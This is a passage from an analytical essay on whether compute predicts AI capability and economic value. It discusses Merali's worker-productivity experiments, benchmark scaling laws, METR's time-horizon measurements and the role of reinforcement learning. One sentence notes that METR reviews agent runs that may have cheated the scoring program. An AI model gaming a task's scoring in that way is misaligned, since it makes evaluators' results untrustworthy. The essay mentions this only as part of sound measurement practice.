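In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) recruited 300 professional translators through freelance websites to translate short English texts into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each translated one text unaided to measure their skill, then five more with an assigned AI model or without AI, for a total of 1,800 tasks. Three experienced translators graded the work out of seven, and a grade of six or more earned a bonus.

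Translators without AI took an average of ten minutes per text, and those using an AI model took 31% less time. Among the translators with AI, each tenfold increase in their model's training compute cut the time per text by 12.3%, raised the translation's grade by 0.25 points, and increased earnings per minute, including bonuses, by 16.1%.

The 12.3% comes from a straight line fitted to times in seconds, which falls by about 51 seconds per tenfold increase in compute. Merali also fitted the logarithm of time, which implies a cut of about 9%. The choice of fit makes little difference within the experiment, because the models covered only a little over two orders of magnitude of compute. It matters a good deal when extending the trend, because the straight line reaches zero seconds after about eight more tenfold increases, which is impossible if a person still has to read the text.

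Most of the gain went to slower translators. A tenfold increase in compute saved 21.1% of the time for those who took longer than the median on the unaided text, compared with 4.9% for the faster half. The latter figure is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size. Both percentages appear to use the same average time as their base, so the gap would probably be narrower if each group were compared with its own average. On this evidence, larger models brought slower translators closer to the speed of faster ones, but it is unclear whether they helped the faster ones work any faster.

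Gálvez and Lombardi (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, found a similar pattern among 1,174 adults who worked on a business problem. AI helped everyone, especially people with less education, but much of the gap between the education groups returned when they then worked without it. Low skill doesn't always mean a large gain, however. In an experiment on learning a technical subject, *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) reports that skill at getting useful answers from the model and checking them predicted who benefited, while grades and prior knowledge did not.

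### Consultants, data analysts and managers

The second experiment bears more directly on professional work in general. For *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, a separate paper with the same main title, Merali (2025) recruited over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, mostly through the research platform Prolific. About 90% of applicants failed a screening survey, and nearly four-fifths of the rest had at least three years' experience. The models ranged from Llama 2 to GPT-5. Participants did tasks such as correcting a junior analyst's report on whether a textile company should expand into Greece. They earned $15 per acceptable task and another $15 if an experienced professional graded it at least five out of seven.

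In May 2025, Merali registered a broader trial of this kind, which was to cover sixteen models and five professions, including solicitors and software engineers. The results include neither of those two professions, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about programmers.

| | Translators | Consultants, analysts and managers |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task without AI | 10 minutes | 27 minutes |
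| Time saved with any AI | 31% | 6% (not statistically significant) |
| Time saved per tenfold compute | 12.3% | 5.9% (not statistically significant) |
| Change in grade per tenfold compute | +0.25 points | About zero |

Merali's headline figure is that AI raised earnings per minute, before bonuses, by 81%, which is hard to reconcile with a 6% saving in time. Part of the explanation is that a few very quick submissions raise the average a lot. Somebody who finishes in five minutes earns $3 a minute, while somebody who takes thirty earns 50 cents. Merali also uses an odd baseline, dividing the gain of $0.56 a minute by $0.69, the regression's estimate for one reference group of tasks. The whole group without AI averaged $0.98, and the unadjusted gain over that average is 50%.

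In the main result on progress, people took 8% less time for each year by which their model was newer. But the regression includes people who had no AI and treats them as users of a model from November 2022, so some of the apparent yearly progress may be the one-off benefit of having any AI. This effect can be large. On tasks that needed no outside tools, grades rise by 0.38 points a year when the regression includes people without AI, but they don't rise with compute among AI users alone.

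### Dividing the credit between compute and software

Merali also estimated how much of the yearly gain came from compute. The calculation takes three steps:

1. The total gain is 0.69% a month, or 8.3% a year. (This is in logarithmic terms, and the ordinary percentage is the 8% above.)
2. A tenfold increase in training compute cuts time by 5.9%. Compute grew about 6.1-fold a year over the period, and log₁₀ 6.1 is 0.785, so a year of compute growth is worth 0.785 × 5.9%, or 4.6%.
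3. Compute's share is 4.6 / 8.3, or 56%. The remaining 44% goes to better algorithms and data, along with anything else that changed, such as users' growing experience with AI.

Using logarithms throughout gives 58%, a figure that also appears in Merali's discussion. The difference is trivial next to the other problems.

The most serious objection concerns the second step. The regression compares people whose models had more compute with people whose models had less, and takes no account of when each model came out. If models with more compute also tend to be newer, they also have better software, and the regression credits compute with both:

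measured effect of compute = true effect of compute + (yearly effect of software × how many years newer a model with ten times the compute is)

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that ten times the compute by itself cuts task time by 3%, a year of software improvements cuts it by 5%, and a model with ten times the compute is half a year newer on average. The regression estimate for ten times the compute would then be 3 + 5 × 0.5 = 5.5%. At Merali's rate of compute growth, the true yearly gain is 0.785 × 3 + 5, or about 7.4%, and compute's share of it is 32%. Merali's method would put that share at 59%, because it would use 5.5% instead of 3% for the effect of compute.

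The usual remedy is to put compute and release date into the same regression, so that it compares models of the same age. Merali mentions such a regression but calculates the published split by subtracting one separate estimate from another. With only thirteen models, a joint regression might have been too imprecise to be useful. The 56% figure for compute's share could also be too low. If having any AI at all inflates the total in the first step, compute accounts for more than 56% of the real yearly progress. Errors in the estimated compute of closed models would also tend to hide some of compute's effect.

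The compute estimate is very imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a 16% saving per tenfold increase in compute to a 6% loss. Even if the yearly total were known exactly, compute's share of it could be anywhere from below zero to above 100%. With an interval that wide, the split's agreement with the usual 3× estimate of software progress is weak support for either the split or that estimate.

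This uncertainty is a serious problem for the strict reading, which holds software fixed. The predictor reading does not depend on the split, since it only requires that work gets faster as models with more compute arrive. The translator experiment is the better evidence for that reading because its slope is statistically clear.

### Better models, but no better joint work

Merali also had graders score the answers that eleven of the models gave without human help on the tasks that needed no outside tools. Each tenfold increase in training compute raised the score by 0.51 points. People working alone averaged 3.52 out of 7, and the best models averaged over 6.

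People working with AI received an average grade of 4.34, and their grades were about the same whichever model they used. The estimated change per tenfold increase in compute was −0.03 points, with a 95% interval of −0.33 to 0.27, which excludes the 0.51 points found for the models alone. People improved on a weak model's draft, but those using the strongest models handed in work well below what the model could produce unaided.

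Merali suggests that people aim for a fixed standard of "good enough" and lower a strong answer towards their own level. That can't be the whole explanation, because the average was 4.34 and the bonus required a five. Many participants with a strong model could probably have doubled their pay by submitting its answer unchanged. Perhaps they couldn't tell how good it was, or didn't paste in the full instructions that the model received when it worked alone. The experiment was not designed to test these possibilities, but *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* supports the first, because its results depended heavily on users' ability to check answers. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) offers a theoretical alternative in which people put in less effort when the AI is more proficient, and this can outweigh the gain from the better tool.

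The translators' grades did rise with compute, so people don't always limit the quality of the work they do with AI. A translator can check a draft against the original sentence by sentence, but someone using AI to write a memo on vendor contracts has no original to compare it with and has to judge whether the reasoning is sound.

Forecasts need to distinguish between AI assisting a worker and AI replacing one. An employer who tracked only how well staff did with each new model would have seen no improvement in quality on these tasks and perhaps a small improvement in speed, while the models' unaided work went from roughly the human average to far above it. How much AI helps workers can therefore be a poor guide to how close it is to doing the work by itself. If a person and an AI together produce worse work than the AI alone, an employer has a reason to remove the person from the task.

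Doing the job without a person is harder for AI. Merali's tasks took under an hour and came with complete written instructions, which many jobs don't provide. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* notes that GDPval, a test of digital work from many occupations, is also limited in realism because its tasks are self-contained. The average of 3.52 came from screened online participants who had a financial reason to finish quickly, so it is a lower standard than the work of a good consultant with a client to keep.

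Merali's projection for the whole economy covers only AI assistance. It estimates that US productivity will rise about 20% over ten years by multiplying three numbers: the share of tasks exposed to AI (19.9%), labour's share of their cost (57%) and the average productivity gain on them (175%). The 175% starts from the 81% above and assumes five more years of 8% time savings. But the formula, from the economist Daron Acemoglu, uses the saving in labour costs, which cannot exceed 100%. A 175% productivity gain means working 2.75 times as fast, which saves 64% of labour costs and lowers the projection to about 7%. Starting from 50% instead of 81% lowers it to about 6%.

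### Tasks that need tools

Merali classed some tasks as "agentic" because they needed several steps with outside tools, such as building a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. AI raised total earnings on these tasks by $0.34 a minute, compared with $1.58 on the others. Newer models also seemed to speed up agentic tasks less, with completion time falling by 4.8% a year, compared with 10.7% on the others.

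The gap between the yearly rates is not robust. When Merali adjusts for participants' background and abilities, the rates become 9.6% and 10.5%. The savings per tenfold increase in compute are also about the same for both kinds of task, and neither estimate is statistically significant. The results therefore show that AI helped less with tool tasks overall, but not that these tasks benefit less from scaling.

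The participants also had only a text chat window, so they did every step outside it themselves. The results therefore provide little evidence about current agents, which operate the tools. Merali has been planning two follow-ups that could fill some of these gaps. One, ECONbench, is a standing panel of consultants, data analysts, lawyers and financial analysts who would repeat standard tasks whenever a major model comes out. The other would run the same kind of experiment on AI research projects lasting several days.

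### Why test scores are harder to predict than loss

Experiments with workers are slow and expensive, so most attempts to link compute to ability use benchmark scores. Even on simple multiple-choice tests, these scores change much less predictably than loss does as compute grows. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues traced the problem to the steps that turn a model's probabilities into a score.

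A model assigns some probability to every possible continuation of a question. To score a multiple-choice question, the evaluator keeps only the probabilities of the listed answers, rescales them to add up to 100%, and marks the model correct if the right answer has the highest. Loss depends only on the probability of the right answer, while the score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong ones. Suppose that on a question with two options, a small model gives the right answer 2% and the wrong one 1%, with the rest spread over unlisted continuations. A larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The larger model has a lower loss on this question because it gives the right answer twice the probability, but it gets the question wrong.

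Schaeffer and colleagues tested how closely performance tracks compute in five model families. On ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, the logarithm of the right answer's probability rose closely with compute (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of questions. The share fell to 40% when probabilities were rescaled to count only the listed options, and fell further when answers were simply marked right or wrong. Other benchmarks showed similar patterns. The models had at most 13 billion parameters, but these scores are calculated the same way for models of any size. Larger models should also learn to rule out tempting wrong answers, and Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that the probabilities of wrong answers might follow their own scaling laws.

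Later work confirms that the link is loose. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites findings that only a minority of scaling laws for task scores extrapolate reliably, and that models with nearly identical loss can perform quite differently. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that performance improves with scale on some tasks, levels off on some and gets worse on others. In that paper, a small neural network trained on past results predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped curve.

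Hard tests have a further problem, which is that small models score close to zero on them and leave no trend to extend. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, get round this by giving the models part of the solution. They might show the first half of a worked answer, for instance, or hide only some of its words. Scores then rise smoothly with both the size of the hint and the amount of compute, and one formula can describe the two together. In its simplest form it is

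accuracy = σ(β₁ × log₁₀ C + β₂ × H + β₃)

where C is training compute, H is the size of the hint, the β values are fitted, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A bigger hint works like more compute, so small models with hints can stand in for larger models without them. To forecast a large model's score on the real test, one puts in its compute and sets H to zero.

Hints make the forecasts much more accurate. Van Adrichem and colleagues used models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP to forecast how a model trained with a thousand times as much compute would score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Their forecast was within 3 percentage points of the actual score of 25.9%, while a standard scaling law fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and harder tests, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

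This is some of the best evidence for the strict reading, because the GSM8K models all came from one series built in the same way. It partly addresses the objection that forecasters can't say which abilities more compute will bring. But the method requires problems with worked solutions, or a stronger model to supply the hints. Partial solutions would be hard to write for work such as managing a client. Van Adrichem and colleagues expect the method to extend to long tasks for agents, but they haven't tested this.

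### How model families and skills differ

A forecast for one series of models may not carry over to another developer's. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, compared 77 models from 21 families on common benchmarks. A single underlying factor, roughly general ability, explained nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and three factors explained about 97%. Within a family, ability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

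S = θ × log C + ν

S is a model's ability and C is its training compute. The slope θ and the starting level ν differ between model families because developers use different data and methods. Two models with equal compute can therefore have quite different abilities, and a single line fitted through all the families predicts ability poorly.

Ruan and colleagues got better forecasts by basing them on models' measured ability instead of compute. From the simple benchmark scores of weaker models, they accurately predicted how GPT-4 would do on two collections of agent tasks, with programming skill an important factor in the prediction. They could not have used compute for this because OpenAI had not published GPT-4's. Their forecasts for some tasks on which ability had seemed to appear suddenly also held up for models released after the paper, including the largest Llama 3.1. So ability can be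 predictable across developers even where compute is a poor guide to it. This is a problem for the view that compute predicts ability, unless the forecaster sticks to one developer or to the leading models.

Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, found that the best balance between model size and training text depends on the skill. They trained models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine levels of compute and tested them on 19 datasets. The best balance had more parameters for factual questions and more training text for code. This difference remained when the training text contained equal proportions of each, so an uneven mixture doesn't seem to explain it, although they checked this only at their smallest level of compute. They suspect that facts are harder to compress than code and so take up more room in the model.

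This evidence means that a forecaster would want to know how compute was divided between model size and length of training, which a total in FLOP leaves out. If a developer trains small models for a long time, perhaps because they are cheap to run, the resulting models will suit programmers better than people whose work depends on remembering many facts. The evidence doesn't show that coding ability grows faster than knowledge for the same compute.

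### Compute limits tested on later models

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a compute-based forecast stays accurate as new methods appear. The researchers collected results for about 7,000 models on six benchmarks. For each amount of pre-training compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed, which is close to the best achieved. They fitted this limit to results from one period and checked it against results from the next.

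On four of the six benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, graduate-level science and two kinds of reasoning, the share of new models below the limit stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. The ceiling for a given amount of compute hardly moved even as developers kept changing their methods. That is good evidence for the predictor reading, though the main test was short, with each period after the first lasting only three months. This measure is also poor at detecting limits set much too high, because even if 100% of models fell below the limit, the result would be only two points off. However, a second measure that penalises such errors was stable too. In a longer check, on models released up to March 2026, the old limits also mostly held.

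Mathematics was the clear exception because its limit kept rising, though the limit on the instruction-following test also rose somewhat. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best score for a 13-billion-parameter model on hard maths problems rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, it rose from 15% to only 52%, and larger models kept their lead.

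The maths figures compare models of the same size, which may have been trained with different amounts of compute. A model with 13 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens takes about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times as much as Chinchilla, although it is less than a fifth of the size. The rising limit at a given amount of compute is therefore better evidence of improved methods. It rose mainly among models with a lot of compute, as it would if the new methods work best at scale. Zhang and colleagues also count only pre-training compute, so any extra compute used for reinforcement learning looks like an improvement in method. They say they don't claim compute is the only driver.

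A forecaster who relied on these limits in 2024 would have predicted results well on tests of knowledge but badly on maths. Programming wasn't among the six benchmarks, but a computer can check the answers, as it can in maths, and that is probably the most important similarity.

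## Whether compute explains the growing length of software tasks AI can finish

The longest consistent record of AI programming ability is the time-horizon series from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, which starts with GPT-2 in 2019. Time horizons and training compute have both grown roughly exponentially since then, so compute is a plausible cause, though the shared trend doesn't prove it.

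### How METR measures a time horizon

In January 2026, METR's test suite had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR pays skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI agent attempts each task six times, within a limit on time and tokens. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which describes the method, several people review any run in which the agent may have cheated the scoring program.

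METR then fits a curve for each AI model:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, a reflects the model's ability, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(a/b) minutes. Fogelson and colleagues use METR's finding that the 50% horizon is about five times the 80% horizon. That ratio determines b, and with that value a model with a one-hour 50% horizon succeeds at about 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

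The percentages are averages over tasks that differ a lot. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes when METR first measured it. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a capable newcomer, such as a freelancer on the first day, not how long the AI works. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. An engineer who already knows the project might also need much less than two hours.

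### A trend that has become steeper

METR found that the horizon had doubled about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025. Its January 2026 revision, *Time Horizon 1.1*, left the figure for the whole period unchanged but showed much faster growth in recent years. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers a computer can check.

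| Estimate | What it covers | Doubling time | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2025 | 2019–2025 | about 7 months | 3.3× |
| METR, January 2026 | Models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× |
| METR, January 2026 | Models since 2024 | 89 days | 17× |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | Includes new, harder tasks | 3.6 months | 10× |

The 89-day figure is based on only a few models, and METR gives no confidence interval for it. The November figure implies slower growth, but the tasks have changed, so it is weak evidence of a slowdown.

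Changing the tasks can alter the trend even when the models stay the same. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53 for its January revision. The estimated length of tasks that a late-2023 version of GPT-4 can finish fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. Mostly because of such changes in the estimates, the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and it has no rigid rule for choosing them.

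The data are weakest for long tasks. The January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours on that suite were unreliable. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of tasks in the whole suite had no valid human time, so METR used an expert's estimate for them.

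These problems affect the level of the horizon more than its growth. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, though a systematic error in the human times could plausibly shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is fairly reassuring for a comparison with compute, which depends only on the growth rate. But METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the doubling time, and outsiders lack the data to check this.

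Nguyen and Fithian raise a problem that does affect the growth in task length. They estimated how hard each task is for AI and compared this with how long it takes people. Difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. It is therefore much easier for AI to progress from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

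Leading models crossed that flat stretch between 2023 and early 2025, so the scale could explain part of the speed-up after 2023. It can't explain all of it, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already above the flat stretch in February 2025, with a horizon of about an hour, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later. That is a doubling every 3.7 months, although the interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes.

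### Deriving horizon growth from compute growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, offer the most explicit argument that compute drives the trend. They start from two equations. In the first, the time horizon Y depends on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by the quality of algorithms A:

Y = F(A × C)

F can be any smooth function at this stage. The second equation is a standard economic model of how research produces ideas:

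dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is research compute, λ sets how much extra research compute helps, and β sets how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. Four steps then lead to the result:

1. Divide both sides of the second equation by A. The growth rate of algorithms is then proportional to E^λ / A^β.
2. Suppose research compute grows at a steady exponential rate. If algorithms lag behind, the ratio E^λ / A^β rises and they speed up. If they run ahead, it falls and they slow down. The ratio settles when A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so g_A = (λ/β) × g_E, where g is a growth rate in logarithmic terms. With compute growing as fast as it has, half of any deviation disappears within months.
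3. By the first equation, the horizon grows at g_Y = γ × (g_C + g_A), where γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%.
4. Suppose training and research compute both grow at the same rate g as total R&D compute. Then g_Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g.

From 2019 to 2025 the horizon and R&D compute each grew at a roughly constant rate, so γ must have been roughly constant too, which makes F a power law. If F remains a power law, the horizon's growth rate will stay proportional to that of compute. For instance, if compute growth slowed from fourfold a year to twofold, its exponential growth rate would halve, and the horizon's doubling time would go from 7 months to 14.

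Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.454 and take λ/β to be about 0.95 at OpenAI. The product γ × (1 + λ/β) is then about 0.89, so doubling R&D compute multiplies the horizon by about 1.85. In their data for OpenAI from 2018 to 2025, the horizon and R&D compute grew at nearly the same rate, which would make the product close to 1, fairly near the estimate of 0.89.

### What the derivation assumes

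Anything that grew exponentially over those years would also have grown in proportion to the horizon. Spending on expert-written training data or the number of AI researchers might fit as well. This account treats compute as the cause because its second equation, a mathematical version of the root-cause reading, makes research compute the only input to better algorithms.

That equation leaves out labour, whether people or AI systems supply it. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is contestable and that they chose it partly for simplicity. Under it, AI cannot speed up its own development, however capable it becomes, unless developers get more chips. If AI's help does matter, the model applies only until that help becomes substantial.

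An appendix adds human researchers to the second equation and gives them about two-thirds of the weight. Halving compute growth then lowers horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because OpenAI's staff has grown only about 1.6-fold a year, far more slowly than its compute. It would be much larger if AI systems started to supply labour that grew at least as fast as compute.

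The assumption that training and research compute grow at the same rate is less worrying. Whitfill and colleagues show that the error from this assumption is proportional to the difference between the two growth rates, and that it disappears if developers split their compute between training and research in proportion to the returns from each.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

If the power law holds, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute among models built with the same methods, and the slope should be the same for different families. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and the Chinese Qwen 2.5, which both come in several sizes, using 30 data points over about four orders of magnitude of compute.

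A single slope for both families gave an R² of 0.906, so it explained about 91% of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark. But the trend flattened at the top. One likely reason is that Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which was too little for the largest model. Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this by calculating each model's loss with the Chinchilla formula, then replacing its actual compute with the smallest amount that could have achieved that loss. This raised the R² to 0.949.

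Some flattening remained, and a curve that allows for it fits slightly better, with an R² of 0.972. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the test decisive. They inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores, and the direct measurements for Llama were less careful than METR's usual work. Both families also came out before most developers began using reinforcement learning on a large scale. Repeating the test on reasoning models would be useful, but few developers release several sizes trained the same way and disclose the compute.

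The test holds methods fixed, so it applies to the strict reading of "compute alone" and can't show whether research compute produces better methods. With γ = 0.454, fourfold annual growth in training compute would multiply the horizon by about 1.9 each year, doubling it about every 13 months. METR observed a doubling every 7 months, so compute alone accounts for a little over half of the observed growth on a logarithmic scale.

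Whitfill and colleagues attribute the rest to algorithms, which implies algorithmic progress of about 3.5× a year. This is close to the 3× that Ho and colleagues found with data on loss and, unlike their estimate, it covers later training stages. But the 95% interval for the 3.5× figure is about 2× to 37×, so the agreement only weakly supports either figure.

### What a slowdown in compute would do

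To see how much a slowdown might matter, Whitfill and colleagues took OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending to 2030 and assumed that chips would keep improving at their past rate. In this projection, compute grows at close to its historical pace until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI then reaches a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend implies. At 80% success, the delay is seven years.

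Slower growth delays harder milestones more, because more of the progress toward them has to come after the slowdown. Diminishing returns lengthen the delays further. With the curve that allows for flattening, a one-week horizon arrives seven years late instead of two, so a small bend in the Llama and Qwen data adds five years to the forecast.

A calculation by Fogelson and colleagues shows how much the source of better methods matters. They consider a developer whose budget stays flat while the rest of the industry keeps spending more. Cheaper hardware still gives the developer 1.36 times as much compute each year, and it benefits from shared software progress of 2.8× a year. The length of tasks its AI can finish grows at about 55% of the leaders' rate, doubling every 13 months instead of every 7.

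If every developer's budget stayed flat, Whitfill and colleagues' proportion would give a much slower doubling time of about 32 months. Research compute would also grow only 1.36-fold a year, and software progress would slow down with it. Someone who doubts that compute is the root cause would expect a doubling time much closer to 13 months.

Whitfill and colleagues' dates already look late, even the ones that assume no slowdown. If the length of tasks that public models can finish doubles every 3.6 months, it would grow from 27 hours to a month (167 working hours) around September 2027.

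### If every step must succeed

Unlike the proportionality result, the step-by-step mechanism in Fogelson and colleagues explains why more compute should lengthen the tasks AI can finish. In this mechanism, the 50% horizon is about 0.69 / ε steps, where ε is the chance of failing each step. If ε falls as a power of compute, the horizon grows as a power of compute, so exponential growth in compute produces exponential growth in the horizon.

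That accounts for the shape of METR's trend but not for its speed. If error per step falls in line with Chinchilla's reducible loss, the horizon grows as compute to the power 0.154. Fourfold compute then lengthens it by a factor of 4^0.154, or about 1.24, and software progress at the rates people usually estimate helps only a little:

| Yearly growth | Effective compute | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
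| Compute only | 4× | 1.24× |
| Compute, and software at 3× | 12× | 1.5× |
| Compute, and software at 10× | 40× | 1.8× |
| Needed for the 7-month trend | over 2,000× | 3.3× |

Software progress can't be the main reason the horizon grows faster than the mechanism implies. In the Llama and Qwen test, which kept software nearly fixed, the horizon rose as compute to the power 0.454, about three times the implied exponent.

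A likelier explanation is that errors on a task fall faster than loss. Loss is averaged over every token of ordinary text, and most of those tokens have no bearing on whether a program runs. A model could therefore make far fewer serious programming mistakes while its loss barely moved. Reinforcement learning targets those mistakes directly, because it rewards finished tasks instead of accurate prediction.

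Agents can also recover from mistakes, which the mechanism rules out. An agent that runs tests usually finds out when it has broken something, just as a programmer does. Suppose an agent corrects half of its errors and a later model corrects 90%, but both make errors at the same rate, ε per step. The share of steps with an uncorrected error falls from ε/2 to ε/10, so the horizon becomes five times as long.

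More inference compute would give an agent more chances to check its work, but an analysis by Toby Ord, cited by Fogelson and colleagues, found sharply diminishing returns from inference compute on METR's tasks. The number of steps may also rise more slowly than the time a task takes people. If people spend much of a long task reading and thinking, a 10-hour task might contain far fewer than ten times as many risky steps as a one-hour task.

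METR's own results suggest that the assumption of independent errors is wrong. If steps failed independently and at the same rate on every task, the 50% horizon would be 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon, but it is about 5 times as long. Those assumptions also imply that tasks of the same length have the same chance of success, which is hard to reconcile with GPT-5 consistently succeeding or consistently failing on many tasks near its horizon. Some tasks are apparently hard for reasons largely unrelated to length, and the extra compute may matter most when it gives a model an ability it previously lacked.

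### Did compute speed up too?

The steeper trend allows a direct test of the proportionality result, because Whitfill and colleagues fitted that result mostly to earlier data. The horizon used to double every 7 months and now doubles every 3.6, so its growth rate has nearly doubled. For the proportionality to hold, R&D compute would have to grow about fifteenfold a year instead of fourfold, which is the same increase in growth rate on a logarithmic scale.

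No public figure for compute growth comes close to that. Training compute for leading language models has kept growing fivefold a year, and growth in sales of AI computing power has slowed since 2024. OpenAI's budget for 2026 is triple that of 2025, which buys roughly four times as much compute if hardware improves 1.36-fold a year, the rate Fogelson and colleagues use. Some of that compute goes to serving customers. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) also says that compute growth hasn't accelerated, but gives no figures.

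A delay between buying chips and releasing models could explain some of the difference, since sales of computing power grew sixfold in 2023. But if task length kept the same relation to compute, sixfold growth would shorten its doubling time only from 7 months to 5.4, and the effect should be wearing off by now. Public estimates of R&D compute are rough, and a single developer's compute can grow faster than the industry's. Still, the estimates would have to be very wrong to miss fifteenfold growth.

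So the proportion has not held since 2024, or at least not with a constant γ. This is also a problem for treating compute as a predictor. A forecaster who started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon in February 2025, saw compute growing steadily and kept the 7-month trend would have expected eight hours by November 2026. Public models reached up to 27 hours, although on different tasks.

Davidson thinks that much of the speed-up may come from AI doing research work. Based on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), he takes additional labour to have roughly doubled the speed of progress there. Outsiders can't easily check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In Whitfill and colleagues' version with labour, research labour would have to grow more than a hundredfold a year to produce the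 current trend without faster growth in compute. AI labour might conceivably grow that fast for a while, but if it hasn't, the trend has another cause.

### Reinforcement learning

The main rival explanation is that developers found a better use for compute. Until 2024 they used almost all training compute for pre-training. Reinforcement learning then grew from a very small base, so its compute could multiply many times over while total training compute kept growing at its usual rate. Reinforcement learning should help most with tasks like METR's, which a computer scores.

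The pattern of progress supports this. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures that consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It found none on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve without external tools. Developers have mostly applied reinforcement learning in other settings. However, WeirdML V2 had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI could have missed a modest acceleration. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, also attributes the gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning. In METR's November update, models did worse on tasks that called for judgement.

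Early gains from scaling up reinforcement learning were smaller than some people had expected. Ryan Greenblatt writes in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that he had seen reasonable arguments that more reinforcement learning would bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, which METR later revised to a little over three and a half hours. Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. Progress had sped up, but a large increase in reinforcement learning had not produced a very large jump. This fits a method that keeps producing gains as developers spend more on it better than a single breakthrough.

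If reinforcement learning is the main cause, the speed-up should eventually fade, because compute for reinforcement learning can outgrow total compute only while it is a small part of the total. In a hypothetical case, a developer has 100 units of training compute, growing fourfold a year, and uses one of them for reinforcement learning, growing twentyfold a year. After one year, reinforcement learning uses 20 units out of 400, and after two years, 400 out of 1,600. After three years it would need 8,000 units out of 6,400, which is impossible, so from then on it can grow only as fast as total compute.

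If Sutskever was right about how much compute reinforcement learning already took in late 2025, developers had nearly reached that point. The horizon should then have grown more slowly in 2026, but a doubling time of 3.6 months in November shows little slowing. He may have been wrong, or developers may have learned to get more from each unit of compute, for instance by building better practice tasks, which would count as software progress. AI's own research work may also have become the cause of the growth.

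These possibilities lead to different forecasts. If the faster trend came mostly from moving compute into reinforcement learning, the horizon could return to doubling about every 7 months, from a higher level, while compute grows fourfold a year. Starting from 27 hours, it would then reach one month in the first half of 2028 instead of September 2027. If AI's research work is the main cause, growth could stay fast or even speed up without any change in the supply of chips.

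## Whether data and compute can keep growing

The forecasts in the last section assume that developers will keep finding more compute and useful training data. The supply of text may reach its limit before compute does, because the rate at which people write doesn't depend on how many chips a company buys.

### How much text a larger run needs

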